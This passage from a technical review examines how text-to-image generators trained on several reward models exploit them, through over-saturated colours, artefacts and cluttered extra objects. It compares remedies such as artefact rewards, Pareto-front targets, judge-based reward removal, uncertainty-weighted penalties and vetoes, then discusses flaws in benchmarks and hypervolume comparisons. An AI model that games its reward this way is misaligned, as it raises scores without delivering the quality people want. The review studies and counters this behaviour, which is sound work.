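A single merge is the riskiest of these methods on the evidence so far, since it worked in some experiments and failed badly in others. Failure is probably more likely when the rewards conflict more or training changes the specialists more. A developer can check for it with little work by comparing one merged generator's scores with the average of its specialists' scores. If the merged generator scores lower, the developer can instead choose a specialist at random at each step, which uses the same LoRAs and takes about as long per image.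 It is not yet known whether a conditioned generator would do better than this random selection, because the *ParetoSlider* experiments include neither Rewarded Soups nor Diffusion Blend.

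## Do several rewards keep a generator from exploiting any one of them?

A generator trained on one score can learn tricks, such as over-saturated colours, that raise the score and spoil the picture. Many developers hope that several reward models will prevent this, because a trick that raises one score may lower another. Suppose a trick changes reward $k$ by $\Delta_k$. Under a weighted sum, the trick pays whenever

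$$\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k>0$$

A second reward keeps a generator from exploiting the first only if the exploit lowers the second score enough to outweigh the gain in the first. If garish colours raise a human preference score by two standard deviations and lower a text alignment score by half of one, training with equal weights on the normalised scores still encourages garish colours.

The main objection is that scorers share blind spots. Suppose the errors of $K$ scorers all have standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

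$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

Averaging four scorers halves the error if their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scorers reduces the error by only 21%, and the reduction can't exceed 29% however many are used. Correlated errors are likely, since many scorers build on CLIP and learned from similar human choices. Training increases the error beyond these estimates because it steers the generator towards images whose scores are too high.

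*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward as hackable if some generator that maximises it is worse than the original generator by the true standard. A weighted sum of imperfect rewards is also an imperfect reward, so the definition applies to it too. Whether adding rewards helps in practice depends on which faults the added scorers detect.

### Faults that both rewards miss

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro in separate runs on HPS, on the object detector Grounding DINO, and on ORM, a vision-language model tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, but the scores of the HPS run began to collapse after about 1,200. No run consistently raised PickScore, VQAScore or UnifiedReward, which were not used as rewards.

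Training on HPS and the detector together gave smaller and steadier gains. HPS still had the greater influence, and the pictures remained over-saturated.

Every run also produced artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. A test on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one defective, helps explain why. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, which is close to chance, and DeQA, which was built to measure image quality, did so in 104. The detector gave most pairs equal scores, and ORM tied on 149. Combining HPS with the detector therefore pairs a score that responds to artefacts almost at random with one that rarely responds to them.

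Hong and colleagues' remedy is a reward for this one fault. ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of a "no":

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The model stays unchanged, and a program improves the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. It collects the images the model misjudges with the current question, has a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions whose answers best match the labels. One final version mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. If some of those pictures were also used to tune the question, accuracy on new images would probably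 be lower.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on WISE, where GPT-4o grades the images. In each cell, the first number is without ArtifactReward and the second is with it.

| Trained on | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 / 0.426 | 0.475 / 0.661 | 0.653 / 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.445 / 0.447 | 0.517 / 0.630 | 0.544 / 0.547 |
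| ORM | 0.442 / 0.467 | 0.580 / 0.636 | 0.598 / 0.584 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 / 0.478 | 0.570 / 0.647 | 0.676 / 0.588 |
| Four rewards (T2I-R1) | 0.466 / 0.495 | 0.593 / 0.645 | 0.673 / 0.600 |

These results support combining rewards more strongly than Hong and colleagues' conclusion, which is that combining them only partly solves the problem. Training on either HPS or the detector alone made images less realistic than the original model's, but training on both made them more realistic. The combined run also scored higher on consistency and aesthetics than either single-reward run. On the smaller Janus-Pro, the combination again beat both single rewards on consistency and realism, though every run there improved on the original model.

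Adding ArtifactReward, which targets the known fault, to HPS alone raised realism by 0.186, compared with 0.095 for adding the detector. ArtifactReward also lowered the aesthetic grade, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

The gain was much smaller on a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned models to grade images. On the smaller Janus-Pro, adding the detector to HPS raised the visual quality grade from 0.424 to 0.448, and adding ArtifactReward to both raised it only to 0.449. Which addition mattered more therefore depends on the benchmark. Both benchmarks use models as judges, so neither shows whether people would notice the difference.

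### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues blame reward hacking partly on the way developers set the training target. Many methods that backpropagate through the reward minimise

$$\mathcal L(x)=C-\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x)$$

where $C$ is a constant meant to represent the highest possible total. But prompts differ in how high a good image can score. When Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, the range of ICT scores varied considerably between prompts. They argue that if $C$ is higher than good images for a prompt can reach, training pushes the generator past them into images that score higher but look worse.

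The constant $C$ can't be the cause, because it disappears from the gradient and so has no effect on training. The problem is that this loss keeps falling as the score rises, with no stopping point. A loss based on the squared distance to a target, like CaPO's, is lowest at the target. That is a good reason to give each prompt its own target, even though the argument about $C$ fails.

Before training, Ba and colleagues set the targets by generating 50 images per training prompt with SD3.5-Turbo. They score the images with CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP, and keep the non-dominated ones, which form the Pareto front. If the four scores were independent, about 19 of the 50 images would be on this front.

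During training, the program compares new images with the front for their prompt and moves dominated ones towards it. Optimal transport determines which image moves towards which point. It finds the plan $\gamma$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\big\|R(x_i)-R(y_j)\big\|^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the reward vector of a new image, $R(y_j)$ is a point on the front, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of image $i$ assigned to point $j$. The shares must cover all the dominated images and all the points on the front. A smoothing term makes the plan faster to compute.

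Suppose the front consists of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8), and two new images score (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5). Matching the images to the front's points in that order gives a total squared distance of 0.26, while swapping the targets gives 0.50. Each image therefore moves mainly towards the trade-off it already resembles. The program backpropagates the distance through the reward models and the last two of the generator's four denoising steps.

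With squared distances, the rewards' different scales matter again. For one prompt at step 300 of a training run, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.09 for ICT and 0.0006 for HP. If the program used raw scores, a typical difference in ICT would count about 22,500 times as much as one in HP. The method raised HP strongly, so the program probably rescales the scores, although the published formula doesn't include this step.

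### A judge that removes rewards

The second part of the method removes rewards that start to damage the pictures. Ba and colleagues collected examples of the damage each reward causes, such as blur and pixelation for CLIP, and over-saturation and vertical stripes for HPS. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares the generator's current pictures with these examples. If it detects a fault, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

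In the run they describe, GPT-4o removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving only ICT and HP. From step 800, the program stopped using the precomputed fronts and moved each image towards other new images that dominated it for the same prompt. A single starting image allows only one transport plan, so the loss at this stage is the average squared distance to the dominating images, apart from the smoothing term.

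GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. Simple statistics were less useful. When HPS began to damage the pictures, the average rewards and their spread didn't clearly change. KL divergence jumped for all four rewards at once, so the jump didn't show which one was responsible.

The added time and expense are small. Computing the fronts took two hours, about 12% of the training time, on a cluster of 24 A800 GPUs. Each training step took 3% longer than with a weighted sum, and each check by GPT-4o cost 1.5 cents.

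### Counting joint improvements

An average across rewards can rise because one reward improves a lot while others fall. Ba and colleagues therefore compare the tuned model's image with the original model's image for each prompt. The joint domination rate (JDR) is the share of prompts on which the tuned model's image dominates the original's. The joint collapse rate (JCR) is the share on which the original's image dominates.

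These rates should be compared with chance. If training changed nothing, and the scores were independent with no ties, each reward would be equally likely to rise or fall. The joint domination and collapse rates would then both be 25% on two rewards and 6.25% on four. Correlation between the scores changes these levels. For normally distributed score differences with a correlation of 0.5, both rates would be 33% on two rewards.

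The table's first four columns give win rates against the original SD3.5-Turbo. JDR₂ counts only ICT and HP, while JDR₄ and JCR₄ count all four rewards. The weighted sum weights ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS by 2, 3, 2 and 3, respectively.

| Version | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | JDR₂ | JDR₄ | JCR₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on HP only | 52.45 | 90.26 | 44.30 | 57.29 | 36.15 | 13.73 | 4.11 |
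| Trained on HPS only | 50.12 | 41.67 | 37.07 | 88.30 | 20.77 | 8.03 | 3.06 |
| Weighted sum | 50.80 | 56.43 | 46.51 | 86.03 | 28.31 | 13.42 | 2.57 |
| Merged specialists, equal weights | 50.55 | 54.17 | 42.16 | 81.92 | 27.02 | 11.15 | 3.74 |
| Full method | 56.43 | 85.23 | 43.63 | 61.70 | 47.98 | 17.10 | 2.39 |

The full method has the highest domination rate on both two and four rewards. Its reported lead over the best baseline, the version trained on HP alone, is about 12 percentage points on two rewards and about 3.4 on four.

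However, the HP-only version's JDR₂ is inconsistent with its win rates. The percentages all fit one comparison per prompt across the 1,632 Parti prompts. This version beat the original on ICT for 856 prompts and on HP for 1,473, so it must have won on both for at least 697, or 42.7%. The reported JDR₂ corresponds to only 590. Unless at least 107 pairs tied exactly on both scores, one of these figures is wrong.

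For the other versions with complete figures, JDR₂ is within 2.5 points of the product of the two win rates. For the HP-only version, that product is 47.3%, almost equal to the full method's 47.98%. Most of the reported lead on two rewards may therefore come from an error in the baseline. The lead on four rewards doesn't have this problem, and chance variation between prompts would not easily explain its size.

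Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that dropping some rewards from training contributed most to producing images that improved on all four. With the precomputed fronts alone, the share of such images (JDR₄) was 7.35%, close to the chance level for independent scores. Adding GPT-4o's checks raised it to 14.89%, and the later stage without precomputed fronts raised it to 17.10%.

The evidence for the transport step is less clear. The version without it has the same JDR₄ and JCR₄ as a baseline that gives each reward a separate target, so the two are probably the same run. But the JDR₂ values differ, at 18.15% in one table and 28.25% in the other.

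### Who made the strong rewards?

Ba and colleagues classify CLIP and HPS as weak because they predict human choices less accurately than ICT and HP. On two sets of human preferences, accuracy was 60.30% for CLIP, 72.88% for HPS, 87.58% for ICT and 88.47% for HP. However, ICT, HP and one of the test sets, Pick-High, come from the 2025 paper *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, which has the same lead author. JDR₂ therefore measures improvement on two of the team's own scorers, which were also the final training rewards.

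The full method beat the original on CLIP for only 43.63% of prompts. Ba and colleagues argued earlier that CLIP undervalues detail, which might explain this result without any loss of text alignment. On ICT, their own measure of text alignment, the full method had a win rate of 56.43%. In two runs with stronger smoothing in the transport step, the CLIP win rate was 51.70% and 48.70%, while JDR₄ stayed above 16%. The fall in CLIP is therefore not inevitable with this method.

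Scores from outside the team provide better support. The full method had the highest average on the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore and ImageReward, none of which were used in training. Its gains over the original were small, for example from 22.74 to 22.82 on PickScore.

Human judgements were more favourable. Ten annotators compared pictures for faithfulness and visual appeal, using prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. They preferred the full method to the weighted sum in the table in 79.57% of comparisons, to the original in 76.34%, and to the version trained on HP alone in 61.29%. The study used 300 prompts, but every reported percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 93, which suggests 93 judgements per comparison. The result against HP alone would then have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

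In the human study, the full method did about as well against the generator trained on the weighted sum as against the untrained generator. People therefore probably saw little improvement from the weighted sum, even though it beat the untrained generator on HPS for 86% of prompts. This looks like reward hacking, and including three other rewards in the sum didn't prevent it. The full method's closest competitor was the version trained on a single reward that predicts preferences well.

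### Using disagreement as a warning

He and colleagues train on one reward and use two other scorers only to detect suspicious images. Their method, GARDO, applies the KL penalty to those images instead of to every image. The program first calculates $w$, the share of the batch that an image beats on a given score. Its uncertainty is then

$$U(x)=w\big(r(x)\big)-\tfrac12\Big[w\big(r_{\text{aes}}(x)\big)+w\big(r_{\text{IR}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

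where $r$ is the training reward, $r_{\text{aes}}$ is the aesthetic score and $r_{\text{IR}}$ is ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on lettering accuracy but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. An image that beats 95%, 90% and 80% has an uncertainty of only 0.10.

At first, the penalty applies to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. The program raises or lowers this share as the average uncertainty changes, though it stayed at around 10% in practice. Two other changes address problems that a KL penalty can leave:

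- The program replaces the reference model with the current generator when the two have moved too far apart, or after 100 gradient steps. An outdated reference therefore doesn't hold training back.
- It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its most similar sibling, as measured by the image-recognition network DINOv3. Near-duplicates then earn less than equally good but unusual images.

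The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The training reward was lettering accuracy in the first group and GenEval in the second. Neither GRPO run divides the advantage by the standard deviation, so the two runs differ only in the penalty.

| Version | Training reward | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lettering, 600 steps* | | | | |
| Original | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
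| GRPO, no penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 19.37 |
| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| *GenEval, 2,000 steps* | | | | |
| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the training reward of unpenalized GRPO and avoided most of the damage to the other scores. In the GenEval experiment, its HPSv3 and PickScore scores still fell slightly below the original model's. The ordinary penalty preserved them better but slowed progress on the training reward.

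He and colleagues also report the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen measures. These are poor evidence of generalisation because both scores help select the images for the penalty. HPSv3 and PickScore are better tests because training doesn't use them.

They also compared GARDO with a run trained on a weighted sum of lettering accuracy (0.8), the aesthetic score (0.1) and ImageReward (0.1). Lettering accuracy rose more slowly in that run, which is unsurprising because the run also had to improve two other scores. The comparison plots only lettering accuracy, so it doesn't show which run made better pictures.

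GARDO needs little extra computation because both added scorers are small. A gradient step took about 49 seconds on eight A800 GPUs, so 600 steps would take about eight hours. GARDO protects against exploitation only when the scorers disagree. If an artefact raises the training reward and leaves the other two scores high, the image's uncertainty stays low and the penalty doesn't apply.

### Comparing images in pairs

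Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that reward hacking happens because GRPO tends to magnify tiny differences between nearly equal scores, which they call an illusory advantage. In one of their examples, the UnifiedReward score kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark.

Their remedy is a model that takes two images at once and picks the better one. An image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against the other images for the same prompt. CaPO's calibrated reward is similar, but it estimates each outcome from separate scores. GRPO then converts these win rates into advantages as usual, including the division by the standard deviation.

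Using win rates doesn't remove the amplification that Wang and colleagues describe. Suppose four images score 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If a pairwise model ranks them in the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are the same as before. Whenever the comparisons produce a complete ranking, the best image gets the same advantage however small its lead. If the model instead chooses almost at random between similar images, the win rates will tend to cluster near one half, and dividing by their standard deviation will magnify the remaining differences.

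Pairwise comparison can still help if the model judges close pairs more accurately than a scorer that sees one image at a time. It also prevents one extreme score from dominating a group. Both benefits depend on the quality of the judge, not on the larger spread of win rates.

GARDO's experiments test the amplification theory. They include GRPO runs without a penalty, both with and without the division by the standard deviation. In the lettering task, leaving out the division raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32, still far below the original model's 9.70. In the GenEval task, it raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91. Amplification therefore seems to explain a small part of the damage in these runs.

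Wang and colleagues report a 5.84% overall improvement on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, with gains of 12.69% on rendered text and 12.04% on logical reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the images. The benchmark tests semantic consistency, so these gains are better evidence that text alignment improved than that visual quality suffered less damage.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. A group of 24 images needs 24 ordinary scores but 276 pairwise comparisons, or 552 if the model compares each pair in both orders. He et al. criticise the method for requiring this much computation and a reward model that can compare pairs.

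### Vetoing known tricks

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026) combines general rewards with checks for specific exploits. The researchers work at Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where users vote between images from anonymous models. Their preference reward is a 27-billion-parameter model trained on about 5 million of these votes. A second reward checks whether the image matches the prompt, using an average of 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt.

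The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred each tuned version of FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, to the original on 1,000 user prompts.

| Training rewards | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraints | 64.2% |
| The same three with vetoes | 63.5% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% |
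| DiffusionNFT recipe with five older rewards | 29.0% |

Combining the preference and faithfulness rewards clearly helped, because each offset a weakness in the other. Training on preference alone gradually led the generator to omit requested content, and with only the faithfulness reward, images lost detail.

Both rewards still failed to catch objects that the prompt hadn't requested. One prompt was for children's toys formed only by steam rising from a cup of tea, but the generator trained on both rewards also put a solid toy horse on the table. The researchers explain that such extra objects can make the requested ideas easier to recognise, so an image can satisfy the faithfulness questions despite the clutter.

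The constraint reward penalises unrequested additions. It applies only to prompts that an automatic classifier labels as strict, because additions may be welcome when a prompt is short and open-ended. Applying it to every prompt reduced the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%.

The DiffusionNFT recipe used the most rewards but had the lowest win rate. It combined PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP throughout training, and added GenEval in one stage and text rendering in another. The recipe also used different prompts and training stages, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. But it shows that using several rewards doesn't by itself keep a generator from exploiting them.

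The researchers examined 205 failures of the model trained on preference, faithfulness and constraints to find how it still exploited its rewards. They found two recurring problems: unrequested garbled text, and photographic images for prompts that specified another style. They wrote a detector for each. The text detector examines only the new image, while the style detector judges whether the new image or one from the original generator looks more photographic. A classifier switches off a detector for prompts where the fault would be acceptable.

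The detectors act as vetoes. Let $z$ be an image's normalised preference score and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The program replaces $z$ with

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

A faulty image with a preference score of +1.8 gets 0 instead, and one with −0.5 keeps its −0.5. The faithfulness and constraint rewards stay the same. Passing the check adds nothing to an image's reward, so the generator has no incentive to satisfy the detector at the expense of everything else. Adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward instead gave a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for vetoes.

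But the vetoes didn't improve the overall result. The model trained with them had a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 64.2% for the model trained without them, and the 95% confidence intervals almost coincide. The two models failed on different prompts, and averaging their weights raised the win rate to 66.0%. Averaging two checkpoints from the run with vetoes gave 64.4%, so part of the gain may come from averaging alone. The paper doesn't report how often the two faults appeared before and after the vetoes were added, which would be the most direct test of whether the vetoes worked.

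The evidence from real users is stronger than in the other studies. In blind votes on the leaderboard, the original FLUX.2-dev was rated 1,133, the model without vetoes 1,190, and the averaged model 1,202. The averaged model's 69-point gain over the original corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Its 12-point lead over the model without vetoes is within the margin of error, so the votes are much stronger evidence for combining preference, faithfulness and constraints than for adding vetoes.

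This approach also needs the most resources. Each FLUX.2 run used 32 GPUs and about 173,000 generated images, and the averaged model required two runs. The developers also needed millions of votes, checklists for 10,000 prompts and a 27-billion-parameter judge running during training. PickScore can replace the model trained on the votes, but the averaged model's win rate then falls from 66.0% to 62.6%. Someone still has to examine the failures and write each detector, so a new trick is not penalized until a person notices it.

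## How can two generators trained on several rewards be compared?

Wang and colleagues' Pref-GRPO method rewards an image for winning pairwise comparisons. They also trained a version with the CLIP score as a second reward.

| Training | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |
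| Pairwise comparisons and CLIP | 70.02 | 71.26 | 3.18 | 22.86 | 1.41 | 6.44 |

Adding CLIP raised the scores on both text-alignment benchmarks and lowered the other four. Neither generator dominates the other, so the better one depends on how much the user values text alignment. Most comparisons have no dominant generator. If two generators were equally good and the six measures were independent, one of them would lead on all six only 3% of the time. Researchers therefore often combine the scores into a single number, which always requires choosing how to balance them.

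### Averages and percentages

An average of raw scores, such as the one in Parrot's results, is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the units of each score. Suppose generator A scores 6.2 on an aesthetic scale from 1 to 10 and 0.70 on text alignment, while generator B scores 6.0 and 0.80. A has the higher average, 3.45 against 3.40. If text alignment is written as a percentage instead, the averages become 38.1 and 43.0, so B ranks higher even though the images are the same.

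Percentage gains remove the units but depend on where each scale places zero. In the *APEX* experiments, training on PickScore alone raised that score from 21.72 to 23.53, a gain of 8%. Subtracting 20 from every PickScore would not change the differences between images, but it would make the gain 105%.

Win rates don't depend on a reward's units or zero point, but they ignore how large the difference in scores is. Ba and colleagues' joint domination rate also shows whether the same images won on every reward, which separate win rates don't.

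### The area under a front

An adjustable generator has a whole front of settings, and researchers usually compare fronts by hypervolume. They first choose a reference point $r$ that is worse than every setting on every reward. Each setting $y$ then covers the box between $r$ and $y$, and the hypervolume is the total volume that the boxes cover, counting overlaps once:

$$\mathrm{HV}(Y,r)=\operatorname{vol}\Big(\bigcup_{y\in Y}[r_1,y_1]\times\dots\times[r_K,y_K]\Big)$$

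With two rewards, the hypervolume is an area. For settings that score (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9), with (0, 0) as the reference point, the covered region consists of three strips, each 0.3 wide, with heights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Its area is 0.27 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.54. Without the middle setting, the second strip is only 0.3 high and the area falls to 0.45.

If one front dominates another, it always has the larger hypervolume. According to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), no other common measure strictly guarantees this. But a larger hypervolume doesn't imply dominance. A generator with a single setting at (0.75, 0.75) covers 0.5625, more than the three settings above, yet it can't serve a user who wants 0.9 on either reward.

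Which generator wins can also depend on the reference point. Suppose one generator has two settings, which score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), and another has a single setting that scores (0.65, 0.65). Measured from (0, 0), the first covers an area of 0.45 and the second 0.42. Measured from (0.2, 0.2), the first covers 0.13 and the second 0.20. Extreme settings lose most of their area when the reference point moves close to their weaker score.

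*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common convention of placing the reference point slightly below the lowest values among the non-dominated results of all the methods tested. The ranking then depends on which methods are compared, because adding one with an extreme setting can move the reference point and reorder the others.

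Rescaling a reward changes the comparison in fewer cases than *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* (2023) suggests when it calls hypervolume extremely sensitive to poor scaling. Multiplying one reward and its reference value by ten multiplies every hypervolume by ten, so the generators stay in the same order. A nonlinear rescaling can change the order. Squaring all the scores in the last example reduces the first generator's area to 0.14 and the second's to 0.18, so the second now wins even with (0, 0) as the reference point. Squaring never changes which of two models is ahead on a reward, and two scorers for the same quality could easily differ by a rescaling of this kind.

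The *APEX* results show how much the choice of reference point can matter. The first column below gives the published hypervolumes, which use the original generator as the reference point. The second uses the same scores with zero as the reference point.

| Version | From the original generator (× 10⁻⁵) | From zero |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on lettering only | 0.00 | 0.343 |
| Trained on PickScore only | 1.11 | 0.312 |
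| Raw scores, equal fixed weights | 0.41 | 0.358 |
| APEX | 4.49 | 0.385 |

APEX comes first either way, but its lead over fixed weights shrinks from 10.9-fold to 8%, and the PickScore version drops from the best baseline to the worst. The lettering version gets zero in the first column because it scores slightly below the original on DeQA (by 0.01) and on the aesthetic score (by 0.07). Hypervolume also tends to grow with the number of settings tested, as in the *ParetoSlider* comparison.

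### Scores from outside the training

Because of reward hacking, a higher score on the training rewards is weak evidence that a method makes better pictures. Researchers therefore also evaluate the pictures with scorers that weren't used in training.

Testing with new scorers works only if their errors differ from those of the scorers used in training. Wang and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 and tested it with three other scorers. PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34 and the aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20. But the generator's UniGenBench score fell from 61.30 to 58.77 and its GenEval score from 62.92 to 59.31, and the pictures became over-saturated. (A later table in the paper gives the same figures for a run on HPSv2 and CLIP together, probably by mistake.) PickScore and ImageReward, like HPSv2, were trained on people's preferences between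 images, so it isn't surprising that they share some of its errors.

### Benchmarks and their judges

Compositional benchmarks check whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. GenEval has 553 short prompts. An object detector finds the objects, CLIP identifies their colours, and a program checks their positions by comparing the detector's bounding boxes. When the benchmark came out in 2023, its results matched human judgement on 83% of images.

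In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that was still true. Three annotators judged each image, giving 23,226 judgements across eight generators. The table shows the percentage of images that passed for seven of the generators.

| Generator | Passed by GenEval | Passed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
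| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval gives Gemini a lower score than Qwen-Image and Bagel, but people gave it the highest score. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, which happens because the detector was trained on ordinary photographs and newer generators make pictures that look different from them. The benchmark is also nearly saturated. When the generators received more detailed versions of the prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of the four newest generators to be correct.

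A later check supports the same conclusion. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling composition during generation, used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of its pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. The check covered only failed pictures, so it doesn't show how often GenEval passes a picture it should fail.

These errors are large compared with the gains researchers report. In their survey of GRPO for generators, Liu and colleagues list an improvement from 0.71 to 0.74 on GenEval as a notable result. Two versions of one generator probably share much of the detector's error, so comparing them is safer than comparing unrelated generators. But a generator trained on the detector can learn to draw objects the way the detector recognises them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pass rate was 7.4 points higher when people judged its pictures than when GenEval did, so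 training could raise its GenEval score by about that much without any improvement people would notice.

DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts. *DynEval* (2026) shows examples in which DPG-Bench and GenEval scores differ from human ratings. The examples were selected by the developers of a competing scorer, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

Newer benchmarks ask a vision-language model about each picture. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 elements, where an element is an object, a count, an attribute or a relation. The best generator in the human study got 85.3% of the elements right, but only 35.8% of its pictures had every element right, so there is far more room for improvement than on GenEval. The automatic version, Soft-TIFA, asks one question per element and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_i$ of a correct answer:

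$$S=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

Soft-TIFA combines probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 into their geometric mean, 0.52. Their plain average is 0.70, so one missing element lowers the score more under Soft-TIFA. Given a correct picture and an incorrect one, Soft-TIFA scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, against 92.4% for VQAScore. But it exaggerated Gemini's lead over Qwen-Image, which was 10.8 points on Soft-TIFA and 4.2 points in the share of pictures that people found fully correct.

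Vision-language judges also become less reliable as new generators come out. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024) found that VQAScore matched human ratings much better than the CLIP score did. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore on three versions of the Qwen vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version agreed well with people about generators older than itself and less well about newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people fell less on newer generators. The newest judge in that test is now a year old, so its agreement with people needs to be checked again on generators from late 2026.

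Wang and colleagues checked UniGenBench's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 400 yes-or-no questions about pictures. It agreed with the majority of five annotators 83% of the time. If its errors are equally likely in both directions and don't depend on the generator, an error rate of $e$ multiplies every difference between generators by $1-2e$, which is 0.66 here. A real lead of 10 points would appear as 6.6, but the order would be right on average. Errors that depend on a generator's style, like those of GenEval's detector, can reverse the order.

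On narrow questions, automatic judges can do as well as individual people. *NegT2IBench* (2026) uses prompts that specify what a picture must not contain, and compared its automatic judge's verdicts on 600 images with labels from 36 annotators. The judge agreed with the majority of three annotators with a $\kappa$ of 0.72, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with one another with a $\kappa$ of 0.66. The judge's score may be higher partly because a majority of three is more consistent than any one annotator.

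An automatic score can also rank generators well but be unreliable for single pictures, because random errors average out over many images. *WeGenBench* measures agreement with experts at both levels. Its measure for pairs excludes any pair tied under either the experts' ratings or the automatic score. This makes the task easier, and two good generators are likely to produce many tied pairs.

### Luck and effort

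Scores vary with the random noise each image starts from. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one image per prompt, a benchmark score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Four images per prompt reduce these to 0.6 and 1.2. Two versions of FLUX.2-klein would then need to differ by about 3.3 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

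Wang and colleagues report a UniGenBench score of 61.30 for the untuned FLUX.1-dev in one table and 60.97 in another, a difference of 0.33. Adding CLIP to Pref-GRPO raised the score by only 0.56, so that gain may be mostly noise. Using the same prompts, seeds and sampling settings for every model, as *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) does, removes some of the noise but not the variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by repeating the training.

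A method can also appear better only because its team put more effort into tuning it. Suppose two methods are equally good and their results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a team tries 20 configurations of its own method and reports the best, that result will beat a single run of the baseline by about 1.9 points on average. Several baselines in this field appear to be single attempts, including the weak Flow-GRPO run that Lee and Choi used for comparison.

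### Asking people

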